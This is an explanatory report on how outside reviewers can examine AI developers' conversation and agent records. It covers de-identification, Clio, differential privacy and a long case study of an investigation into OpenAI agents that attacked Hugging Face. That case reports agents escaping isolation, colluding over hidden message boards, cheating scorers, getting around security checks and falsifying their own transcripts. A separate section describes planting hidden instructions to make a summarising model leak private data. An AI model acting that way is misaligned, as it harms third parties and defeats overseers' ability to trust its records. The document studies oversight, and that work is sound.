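These percentages describe 19 people who came forward because something had gone wrong, and the team excluded logs that showed no delusions, so a reviewer can't use them to estimate how common such conversations are. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) studied 390,447 messages, also from 19 people, but it recruited through the same organisation, so the samples probably overlap and shouldn't count as separate confirmation. The researchers didn't know which model eight of those participants had used, so a reviewer checking a claim about a particular model would have to leave their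 logs out.

Donated logs work better as test material. *DelusionEval* (2026) turned transcripts from 18 users into 677 conversation histories. It gives these histories to other models, checks the replies for behaviours linked to delusions, and compares the replies with the original chatbot's. A reviewer can run such a test on a new model without any of the developer's records.

A user's consent doesn't remove the privacy problem. The vet could donate her conversation, but she couldn't consent for her husband. Some participants in the study by Moore and colleagues had also appeared in news reports, so a reader might match a published extract to a named person. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), which analysed 185 reports from users and people who knew them, withheld the free-text answers for privacy. Other researchers can apply for the de-identified coded data but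 must sign a data-use agreement, so they too work under confidentiality terms.

### De-identified samples

A developer can instead remove or change identifying details in a random sample of conversations and give the sample to the reviewer. Of the four methods, only this one lets an outsider read ordinary conversations from people who didn't volunteer.

Deciding what to change is difficult. A cautious editor might reduce the vet's message to "I work in health care, I can't sleep after an accident involving a relative, and I've started taking a drug from work." Nobody could identify her from that, but the reviewer could no longer judge whether the chatbot gave the right warning, because the right warning depends on the drug.

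It would be better to keep the ketamine and change the island to a city and the ferry to a bus. The editor can do this only if they know that the review is about drug advice, which is another reason to settle the questions first. The editor must make the same changes in the chatbot's replies. The edits also change the transcript's hash, so someone bound by confidentiality should compare a few originals with the edited versions.

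Automatic tools for removing personal details miss some of them. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) had four families of AI models summarise 100 invented medical conversations, with instructions to leave out personally identifiable information. Depending on the model, the disease still appeared in 39% to 73% of the summaries and the person's gender in 53% to 63%. Neither is a name, but ordinary details can identify someone when combined, as job and location do for the only vet on an island.

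A developer can test a sample of conversations before releasing it. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* shows one way to do this, with the 53 interviews whose subjects an agent had already traced. After software rewrites an interview, three AI models with web search try to identify the interviewee. A separate test uses lists that include 340 facts about the interviewees to check how much useful content remains. The developer should run both tests, since a transcript with everything deleted would pass the first.

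Mistakes are hard to undo once a dataset is public. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations that people shared in exchange for free access to GPT models. Its creators redacted personal information, but according to Annamalai and colleagues the dataset still contained several sensitive conversations, which have since been removed. Anyone who downloaded the earlier version may still have them. A reviewer who works under an NDA and deletes the files afterwards poses less risk, so the developer can remove less detail.

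### Classifiers run by the developer

A classifier is a program, now often a language model, that assigns each conversation to one of several fixed categories. The developer runs it on its own servers and gives outsiders only the total for each category.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used this method. Its sample contained about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, according to Harvard, and no one on the research team saw the content of any message. Annamalai and colleagues describe the process. An internal OpenAI tool called Privacy Filter first removed personal information. Five classifiers then labelled the messages, with up to 333 possible labels each, and the researchers published only results that combined data from at least 100 users.

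David Deming, who co-wrote the study, said on his blog forklightning that the team used GPT-5 to classify messages by topic, whether they were about work, what the user wanted, and how satisfied the user seemed. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to over 70% in a year, and that about one message in ten involved tutoring.

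The study excluded business and education accounts, people under 18, and logged-out users. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* lists these gaps along with classifier errors, especially on nuanced or multilingual conversations. The exclusions are reasonable for a study of everyday use, but the data couldn't support a claim that ChatGPT is safe for children. The study shows that the method works at scale, but it isn't an example of independent review because most of its authors were OpenAI researchers.

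In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and MIT used both automated classifiers and consenting participants. They ran the classifiers on over 3 million conversations to find signs of emotion, and surveyed more than 4,000 users. They also ran a 28-day randomised trial with close to 1,000 people, because totals from real use can't show whether the chatbot changed how people felt. In the trial, the effects of voice conversations depended partly on people's initial emotional state and how long they used the chatbot.

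The analysis of real use found that a small number of users had a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. An average over all users would hide this group, so a reviewer should also ask for results on the heaviest users.

As with remote execution, a reviewer who sees only totals has trouble noticing mistakes. To help find them, the reviewer could mix a few hundred messages from donated logs, already labelled by people, into the developer's test data and ask how many the classifier caught. The donors would have to agree, since their messages would go back to a developer.

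### Automated summaries of groups of conversations

Fixed categories are no help with a problem nobody has thought of. Anthropic built Clio to find such problems by letting the groups emerge from the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five steps:

1. **Extraction.** A model reads each conversation and records features such as its topic, leaving out private details. For the vet, it might write "coping with insomnia and drug use after an accident".
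2. **Clustering.** Software converts each topic description into a list of numbers, so that similar meanings get similar numbers, and groups the ones that lie close together.
3. **Description.** Another model reads examples from each group, or cluster, and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
4. **Hierarchy.** Clio sorts thousands of small clusters under a few dozen broad headings.
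5. **Exploration.** An analyst browses the clusters on a map and can colour them by language or by how often the model refused a request.

Clio also discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations. A model deletes any cluster whose summary still contains private information, including details about small groups, such as a village of 100 people.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final clusters. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio also detected real abuse, including a network of automated accounts using Claude to write spam for search engines.

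#### The 2026 pilot with outside researchers

Anthropic later renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The teams wrote the questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the teams received only clusters and totals.

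The contracts limited Anthropic's review to user privacy, information that could help people misuse Claude, confidential information and research accuracy. They also explicitly allowed the researchers to publish findings inconvenient for the company. These terms are better than a general right of approval, although Anthropic kept the final decision on which data to share.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the company altered or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of the clusters in each study and told the researchers why. The clusters it withheld because of misuse described how people got around its safeguards. Withholding them is a sensible precaution for research on the economy or on emotions, but it would remove the main evidence from a review of the safeguards.

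Nobody could read the underlying conversations, so badly worded questions were hard to catch. The teams first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers. Some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's users, who do less casual and creative writing than WildChat's users. Anthropic dropped one question from Oxford's results because it suspected the wording had produced misleading clusters.

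Safety questions are especially likely to produce false findings. If a question asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation, Claude will find a fault in every one, so Anthropic advises adding an answer such as "nothing notable". It also warns that cluster names tend to reflect the worst interpretation of the conversations, and advises against using them to measure how common a harm is. The published accuracy figures cover only topics, and Anthropic had not validated Clio's judgments of a model's behaviour in the same way. A reviewer can use clusters to discover a possible problem but needs a tested classifier to measure how often it occurs.

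#### Attacks on the summaries

Before publishing the pilot's data, Anthropic gave it to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users. They failed, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially.

Annamalai and colleagues tested a stronger attacker who can add conversations to the data. The attacker plants conversations that resemble the target's and contain hidden instructions for the summarising model. If the planted conversations end up in the same cluster as the target's, the published summary may reveal the target's secret.

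The researchers built their own copy of Clio and mixed invented medical conversations with 1,000 from WildChat. The attacker knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the disease. With Claude models, the attack succeeded for 39% of targets, compared with 22% for guessing from those facts alone. A more careful attacker, who answered only when a summary revealed the disease, named one for 17% of targets and was right every time. With Alibaba's Qwen models, this attacker named a disease for 65% of targets and was almost always right.

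The attack gets harder as the data grows. Among 100,000 conversations, it exposed 2% of targets with Claude models, even though the attacker knew five symptoms in that test. In another test, Clio's auditing model flagged none of the 163 summaries that revealed a disease.

Anthropic considers planted conversations possible but impractical, because it reveals the sampling period only after a study and the planted conversations would have to be among those randomly sampled. Annamalai and colleagues reply that a researcher on the study, or an acquaintance of one, might know its design in advance.

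Random sampling gives strong protection to any particular person. Suppose the developer samples one conversation in 1,000 and the smallest permitted cluster is 50. An attacker would need to plant about 49,000 conversations to get 49 into the sample, and the target's conversation would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sampled. But the attack is a serious concern if a safety review covers every conversation from a particular week, or every one that the developer's monitors flagged, because there is then no sampling to protect the target.

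### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a published result can reveal about any one record, whatever the attacker already knows. It works by adding random noise. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains a single extra record, let $M$ be the procedure that produces the published result, and let $E$ be any set of possible results. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use the standard definition, under which $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every $E$,

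$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta.$$

The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and $\delta$ (delta) is a small allowance for failure, such as 0.00001. Ignoring $\delta$, if $\varepsilon = 0.1$, any result is at most about 1.1 times as likely with the vet's conversation included as with it left out. The limit rises to about 2.7 times at $\varepsilon = 1$ and about 72 billion times at $\varepsilon = 25$, which guarantees almost nothing.

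The idea is close to one of the checks the EDPB suggests for inference, which compares what someone can conclude about a person when that person's records are in the data and when they are not.

Urania, from Google Research, applies differential privacy to a system like Clio. It adds noise when it chooses cluster centres and when it estimates cluster sizes, and it skips clusters whose noisy size falls below a threshold. For each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords per sampled conversation from a fixed list. Urania adds noise to the keyword totals and keeps the keywords with the highest noisy totals. The model that writes the summary receives only these keywords, so it has no private text to repeat. The total $\varepsilon$ is the sum of the $\varepsilon$ values for the three noisy steps.

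In tests by Annamalai and colleagues, the careful attacker's answers were right 15% to 51% of the time against Urania at $\varepsilon = 25$ and 58% to 100% of the time at $\varepsilon = 50$, compared with 100% against Clio. Both settings give far weaker privacy protection than a real system should, so it is encouraging that $\varepsilon = 25$ helped at all.

Because of its privacy protection, Urania covers fewer topics than an ordinary system. Its guarantee applies to each conversation, so someone with 50 conversations gets less protection than someone with one. The keyword list has about 200 entries in some versions, and if none of them fits a new kind of harm, the summary can't mention it.

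Google has since used Urania on real requests for images. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) presents Urania as a way to learn from users' requests without relying on a model to remove every private detail, and reports that evaluators preferred its summaries to non-private ones. *SHIP* (2026) compares a newer system with Urania and other methods that offer the same kind of guarantee.

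### When a rare harm disappears

Suppose a chatbot encourages someone to misuse a prescription drug in 10 of 1,000,000 conversations, each with a different user. The developer publishes results only for groups of at least 100 users, so the harm doesn't appear, and a reviewer can't tell whether it happened 10 times, 99 times or never.

A differentially private count could reveal it. The developer counts the affected users, with each user counted at most once, and adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, which makes small errors likely and large ones rare. The chance that the noise exceeds $t$ in either direction is $e^{-\varepsilon t}$. Setting this to 5% gives

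$$t = \frac{\ln 20}{\varepsilon} \approx \frac{3}{\varepsilon}.$$

| Privacy level | Size of the noise, 95% of the time | Published count when the true count is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon = 1$ | Up to 3 | 7 to 13 |
| $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | Up to 6 | 4 to 16 |
| $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Up to 30 | −20 to 40 |

At $\varepsilon = 1$ the reviewer could clearly see the harm. If nobody had been affected, the chance of a published count of 7 or more would be about 1 in 2,200. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the reviewer couldn't tell 10 cases from none.

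The reviewer can't ask unlimited questions at $\varepsilon = 1$, because the privacy losses add up. Ten such counts about the same users could bring the total to $\varepsilon = 10$. Keeping the total at 1 would leave 0.1 for each count, and the noise would again hide the ten cases. A reviewer should use most of this allowance on the few harms that matter most.

Classifier errors can be a bigger problem than the noise. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 would produce about 1,000 false alarms in a million conversations, and the ten real cases would make no visible difference to the count. Someone would have to read the flagged conversations before the developer published a count. The developer's own staff could do it, but an outside reviewer on the developer's premises would make the count more credible.

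Developers can keep the threshold from hiding a rare harm by analysing more conversations, without adding any noise. At the same rate of one case per 100,000 conversations, 20 million conversations would contain about 200 cases, enough to meet a minimum of 100 users. Summarising all 20 million would cost about $10,000 at Clio's 2024 prices, which a large developer can easily afford. This works only if the full data contains enough cases. A chatbot with 5 million conversations in total would have about 50, and the threshold would hide all of them.

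A count also can't show what the chatbot wrote. The developer could itself ask the affected users for permission to show the reviewer their conversations, without telling the reviewer who they are. Some would refuse. The request could also frighten someone in the vet's position, so an ethics board should approve the wording first.

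## Checking that the records are complete: the Hugging Face investigation

To guard against gaps in a developer's records, reviewers can ask the developer to confirm in writing that nothing important is missing, and they can compare the records with some other trace of the same events. The investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face did both and published enough detail for readers to check their calculations.

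### Written assurances

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system read the model's reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. Training can teach a model to hide such thoughts, so that check alone proves little. METR also used an "assurance checklist" to ask OpenAI to confirm assumptions that METR's conclusions depended on. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading.

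METR used a similar checklist that October, when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether its models might sabotage the company's work or help cause a catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR followed up on some of the answers by asking how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, what the company had done about a "deceptive AI persona" in early snapshots of the model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the assessment. Anthropic replied partly in writing and partly in calls. Follow-up questions like these make assurances more useful because the reviewer can compare detailed answers with the company's other documents.

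The public usually can't make that comparison. METR published the questions it asked Anthropic but couldn't publish the answers. In the GPT-5 report, as Sato explained, OpenAI's redactions included the wording of the checklist. Readers therefore know that METR found the answers reassuring, but they can't check them for loopholes. "We are not aware of any relevant transcripts that we have not supplied" is a much weaker assurance than "We searched every agent run from June for these three terms and supplied every match," which describes a search that someone could repeat.

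OpenAI was still giving METR written answers of this kind in June 2026. For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received updated answers to a questionnaire it had developed for its Frontier Risk Report.

### Testing one record against another

Suppose a developer gives a reviewer what it says are all the transcripts of its coding agents' work in June. The developer's code archive separately lists every change the agents made. The reviewer picks 50 of those changes at random and looks for the transcript of each one. If ten have no transcript, the transcripts for about a fifth of all the changes are probably missing.

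This check works best when different systems produced the two records, because a fault in one system is less likely to affect both. The reviewer also needs the full second record, because if the developer selects the changes as well as the transcripts, both records can have the same gap.

The second record in the Hugging Face investigation was a message board that the agents had created for themselves. A message whose author appeared in none of the transcripts was a sign that the transcripts were incomplete.

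### What OpenAI and the investigators agreed

The attack arose from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises that OpenAI gave to tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible.

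OpenAI agreed on July 29 to let three people investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, whom METR contracted for the work. The agreement listed seven questions. The table gives the answers METR published on August 26, which it called preliminary.

| Agreed question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and were they meant for release? | About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls HPIM (highly persistent internal model), and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public |
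| What instructions did the agents have? | To solve hacking exercises using only the specified flaw in each target program |
| What did they do, and in what order? | They set up the main message board on July 8, began the attack in earnest on July 11, and mostly stopped on July 12, when many runs ended at once |
| How did they reason? | Nearly all wanted information about how the exercises were scored; many knew the attack was out of bounds but joined anyway |
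| Did they conceal their actions? | Many tried to deceive an automated scorer and get around security checks; there was little sign of hiding from people |
| Did they collaborate? | Yes, through more than 70,000 messages and files |
| Did the exercises contribute? | Yes, because an estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit as instructed, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat |

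The first six questions closely matched ones in METR's July proposal for investigating such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh to be included. It is reasonable, but its answer draws attention to a flawed set of exercises and away from OpenAI's training, which was outside the investigation's scope.

The agreement also excluded the questions of whether the attack was part of a broader pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators couldn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes.

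OpenAI also set the period in scope, which ran for 18 days, from June 26 to July 13. The investigators saw only one transcript and no messages from the first 11 days. OpenAI attested that it had wiped an earlier message board on July 6, when it replaced the affected software, and that the investigators were missing no critical steps from the interim. The report therefore relies mainly on written assurances for more than half of the agreed period.

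The investigators could not run HPIM to test their explanations. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for each dataset. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, whom they found forthcoming. METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis.

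### From 80 transcripts to about 1,300

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. It invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six days on its premises.

| Visit | Agent transcripts | Message board entries |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 at first, then about 285 | About 150,000 at first, then about 1.2 million |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | About 1.2 million |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | About 1.2 million |

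The board's 1.2 million entries contained only about 63,000 ordinary messages and 6,000 files, because agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. OpenAI handed over the full set late on the last day of the first visit, which left the investigators almost no time to study it. In the draft they submitted on August 1, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

On August 3 the investigators sent OpenAI a detailed proposal for broader data, but offered to continue with the existing records if the report clearly described the gaps. OpenAI chose to continue, saying it would need substantial extra time to assemble the broader data. During the second visit, the investigators learned that OpenAI's staff had picked the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses or of the vulnerabilities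 the agents used.

A search like that is a sensible way to find the most active attackers quickly, but it could miss agents that helped the attack without mentioning any of the search terms. It is therefore poorly suited to finding out how 1,200 agents organised themselves.

In their second draft, submitted on August 7, the investigators warned that the 285 transcripts seemed to contain only a minority of the activity related to the attack and that the report could be missing important events. OpenAI checked this, reached a similar conclusion, and invited them back. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some the investigators already had. These were the transcripts of the two models' ExploitGym runs from July 7 to 13 that contained the message board's address.

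This selection rule was much better because anyone with access to OpenAI's records could repeat the search and the company's staff had little room to decide which agents mattered. A reviewer could ask for such a rule at the start, before using two visits to examine a selection whose basis is unclear.

### The completeness test

During the second visit, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board, leaving out files. They then had an AI agent search the 285 transcripts for the author of each. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the search found the authors of three.

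OpenAI searched more thoroughly for the same 15 authors and found six of them. It also drew a larger sample of 2,000 messages, narrowed it to around 300 that were very clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those to an author in the 285 transcripts.

METR's report gives these results without margins of error, but readers can calculate them. If a search traces $k$ of $n$ messages, the estimated share is $\hat p = k/n$. Wilson's formula, which works reasonably well for small samples, gives a 95% interval of

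$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

| Test | Messages traced | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's search of 285 transcripts | 3 of 15 | 20% | 7% to 45% |
| OpenAI's search for the same authors | 6 of 15 | 40% | 20% to 64% |
| OpenAI's larger sample | About 75 of 300 | 25% | 20% to 30% |

METR's result of three out of 15 was enough to support its warning, since even the top of the interval is below half. Six out of 15 would not have been enough, because the true share could then have been as high as 64%. OpenAI's larger sample was conclusive.

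These intervals account only for random sampling error, not for authors the search missed. The first two rows of the table show that METR's agent found three authors where OpenAI later found six, so the agent missed at least half of the authors it could have found.

A simple correction is possible. Let $c$ be the share of messages whose authors are in the transcripts, and $s$ the chance that a search finds an author who is there. The share traced, $t$, will be about $c \times s$, so

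$$c \approx \frac{t}{s}.$$

If OpenAI's search found five in six of the available authors, tracing 25% of the messages would mean that the transcripts covered 30% of them. METR says OpenAI's check implies coverage of roughly 30%. To measure $s$ directly, a reviewer could run the search on messages whose authors are already known and count how many it finds.

#### The coverage finally reached

The investigators repeated the test on the full set of about 1,300 transcripts, using 100 new messages on any subject from July 7 to 13. The AI agent found the exact action that had posted 93 of them. For six more it identified an agent that had probably written the message, or a script that had sent it, but not the action. It found no author for the remaining message. (METR's detailed breakdown lists seven cases in the middle group, which would bring the total to 101, so it may have counted one message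 twice.)

METR concluded from this that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. The confidence interval for 99 out of 100 is 94.6% to 99.8%, which supports about 95% or more, but "well over 95%" is slightly too strong.

Most of the transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' computing environments sometimes reset and erased recent entries. Some transcripts also stopped while the agent was apparently still running. METR estimated that its records captured a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board (93 out of 100, with an interval of 86% to 97%). A separate calculation suggested that resets caused a loss of 3% to 4%.

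#### What the test could not detect

OpenAI selected the final transcripts by searching for the board's address, and the test began with messages from the board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board could therefore be missing from the transcripts, and the test would not detect the gap. The earlier selection reduces this risk somewhat because it included searches for Hugging Face's addresses. About 100 of the 1,300 transcripts came only from that earlier selection.

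Agents also communicated elsewhere, including through an outside file service and datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that agents exchanged through the same software. METR considered the estimate consistent with what it had seen but didn't check it carefully.

The board could have been incomplete too. Investigators saw agents try to delete messages but saw no attempt succeed. By July 19, agents had gained control of the system that stored the board, and OpenAI copied the board on July 20. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had changed the messages but couldn't rule it out. OpenAI had left those last days out of the investigation's scope, so METR had no transcripts from them, which made it harder to verify the evidence that was in scope. Future agreements should let reviewers see whatever they need to test the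 records, even if it comes from events outside the investigation's scope.

### What the wider data changed

After the second visit, the investigators understood how agents had justified the attack and what kinds of messages they had sent, but were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. With the fuller records, they could connect almost any message to the agent that wrote it, see what that agent had been thinking, and follow a project from one agent to the next.

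Some of the investigators' earlier readings turned out to be wrong. They had mistaken "PHASEONE", an agent name that appeared throughout the messages, for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. Two agents used the name. One had started the board, and the other sent hundreds of assignments to other agents and, while active, issued about 10% of all the assignments on the board. The investigators had also been unsure whether each name on the board belonged to a single agent, and the fuller data showed that it usually did.

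On the third visit, the investigators also found that agents had falsified some entries in their own transcripts. Having more data only partly explains the discovery, because their earlier AI search for deception had missed the falsifications. They found examples while following up on that search, then designed a new search specifically for tampering.

If OpenAI had published the August 7 draft unchanged, readers would have known that records were missing but could not have known that the transcripts were partly false.

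Some findings still rest on earlier, smaller samples. The investigators scanned 10 to 30 transcripts to check whether agents understood that the attack was out of bounds. They found strong evidence of this in those transcripts, but the sample is too small to estimate reliably how many of the 700 attackers understood it.

### Entries the agents had falsified

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or just over 7%, contained an entry that didn't match what the agent had done. METR believes the true number is somewhat higher, because its search missed several cases it knew about. OpenAI had not set up an automated scorer to read the transcripts and disqualify agents for cheating, but the agents believed it had.

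All the falsifications METR found were small experiments and easy to recognise. In one, a command that should have printed one word appeared to print another. METR looked for subtler or more extensive changes and found none. It argued that if agents had progressed from crude tests to tampering that left no trace, some cases in between should have turned up. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on an AI search that had already missed known examples.

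A completeness test does not detect false entries. An agent with a doctored transcript still counts as present, and its messages still trace back to it. If OpenAI had sent reviewers a signed hash of each entry at the time, that would not have helped either, because the false entries were already false when OpenAI's system recorded them.

Reviewers need records that the agents couldn't reach, such as network logs kept by a separate system or the victim's own logs. METR relied on timelines from OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details of the attack, and Hugging Face's account gave it at least one source outside OpenAI's control. In October, METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

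The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, giving only an approximate start and end time for each run. The investigators needed those times to work out which agents had influenced which, so they estimated them from the points where an agent had looked up the time. They tested this method in about 139,000 trials by hiding a known time and trying to recover it. The typical error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off, and the trials favoured stretches where agents had checked the time often. OpenAI supplied the true times of 20 actions, which broadly confirmed the method.

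### Using AI to read the transcripts

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. If the average transcript were only that long, reading all 1,300 would take 65,000 hours, whereas three people working eight hours a day for six days have a total of 144 hours.

The investigators therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They ran 12 searches over the full set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people, helping other agents or tampering with transcripts. For every section of a transcript, the model listed relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and some chosen at random, and wrote a summary. The investigators checked selected passages themselves.

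In one search, the investigators looked for agents that had considered alerting a human to the cheating or the attack. The search returned ten cases, of which between three and six were genuine, and none of those agents had alerted anyone. The investigators could check all ten by hand because there were so few. For some of the other searches, they didn't have time to read much of the analysis, which came to well over a thousand pages in total.

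METR describes several mistakes that it caught late. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one incident, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was malicious. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning.

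GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR acknowledges that its method would not have been reliable if the model had deliberately misled the investigators, and that reading about agents colluding might have encouraged the model to do so. METR noticed no lies but wasn't confident that it would have detected them.

Ordinary error and bias seem a more likely problem than a cover-up, since METR observed both error and bias. If the analysis agents were too charitable, the report may understate how deceptive the attackers were. This would most affect its finding that agents rarely tried to hide from people. The finding that 1,200 agents took part is more reliable because it depends much less on a model's judgment of motives.

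A model from another developer would have had less reason to sympathise, but using one through that developer's servers would have meant sending OpenAI's raw chains of thought to a competitor. Running an open-weight model on OpenAI's own computers would have avoided that. It might have been less capable, so it would have made most sense as a second reader for the questions about deception. The investigators could then have concentrated on the passages where the two models disagreed.

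### What OpenAI removed from the report

OpenAI had agreed from the start to let the investigators publish a high-level description of the scope and terms, but it could remove any other non-public information. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 to protect its intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased others.

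The paraphrases preserve the general meaning, and METR marks each one, along with any part whose meaning it was unsure of. But exact wording matters for judging what an agent intended. For example, an agent that wrote "suspicious" might have been worried about a person or an automated filter, and readers need the surrounding words to tell which. With paraphrases, they have to trust the investigators' interpretation, which in many cases began with an AI model's reading.

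OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used HPIM, the size of the agents' computing budgets, and details of the resets, including how many there were. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to METR's conclusions, but this statement covers only the seven agreed questions. The agreement did not cover why the agents behaved as they did, and the missing context about HPIM's training could matter a great deal for that question.

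Besides removing information, OpenAI commented on the drafts, and the investigators revised the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it was published. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI published its 37-page report on the same day as the 91-page independent analysis. Because OpenAI had drawn on the investigators' work, agreement between the two reports is not fully independent confirmation.

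### Whether the investigation is a good precedent

METR called the investigation a strong precedent. OpenAI brought in outside investigators while its own inquiry was still under way. It gave them more than a thousand transcripts with the raw chains of thought, and attested that the transcripts were unredacted. It also answered their questions, supplied more data when they asked, and raised their rate limit on its model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Unlike many reviewers, the investigators could tell readers about the restrictions.

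The New York Times took a less favourable view in an article headlined "After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash". The AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, reproduced a passage in which its chief scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, said that outsiders can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property. Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021, saw no reason why AI companies should be different. According to METR, OpenAI attributed the redactions to intellectual property and the missing data to lack of time.

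Events soon strengthened the objection to the scope. On September 4, nine days after the report appeared, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had used a German website for programmers as another message board in May. According to The Next Web, two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the activity by searching the open web, without access to OpenAI's systems. They and their colleagues counted more than 15,000 edits. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published its story.

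The METR and Redwood investigators had heard something similar from several OpenAI researchers, who said the models had been improvising message boards since at least May. The report mentions this in a footnote, but the investigators could not pursue the question of a broader pattern because it was out of scope. The public learned more about that question from two people with a web browser than from the three investigators inside the company.

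METR depended on OpenAI's goodwill at every stage. The company could have declined to invite the investigators back after either draft, and it can choose someone else next time. METR says in a footnote that its work depends on strong relationships with companies and that it didn't want to discourage them from allowing future investigations. These considerations influenced judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although METR stands by its conclusions. Readers can't tell which judgment calls were affected, and a less candid reviewer would have the same incentives without disclosing them.

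The investigation is a good precedent for access to records but a poor one for scope and control of the text. OpenAI at first declined to assemble the fuller data, then produced most of what the investigators wanted within about two weeks, after their draft had warned that the existing transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI deserves credit for this, since it could have published with the warning in place. A reviewer negotiating a similar agreement should ask for the right to test whether the records are complete and publish the result. The reviewer should also ask the developer to commit to supplying more data if coverage falls below an agreed level, such as 90%.

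## Agreeing on redactions and publishing the findings

After writing up the findings, a reviewer has to settle with the developer what the public may read. This usually takes five steps:

1. **Private report.** The reviewer sets out every finding with its evidence, including secrets.
2. **Comments.** The developer points out errors and missing context, and the reviewer decides what to change.
3. **Requested redactions.** The developer marks the passages it wants to keep from the public.
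4. **Agreed wording.** The two sides look for a version that keeps the point and protects the secret, such as a range in place of an exact figure.
5. **Public report.** The reviewer publishes the result with a redaction summary statement, which tells readers whether the developer removed anything important to the conclusions.

It helps if the developer finishes commenting on the draft's accuracy before it proposes redactions. It should have to say whether it considers a figure wrong or confidential, and to argue its case if it considers the figure wrong. If comments and redactions arrive in one marked-up draft, the reviewer may be unable to tell whether the developer disputes a finding or wants to hide it.

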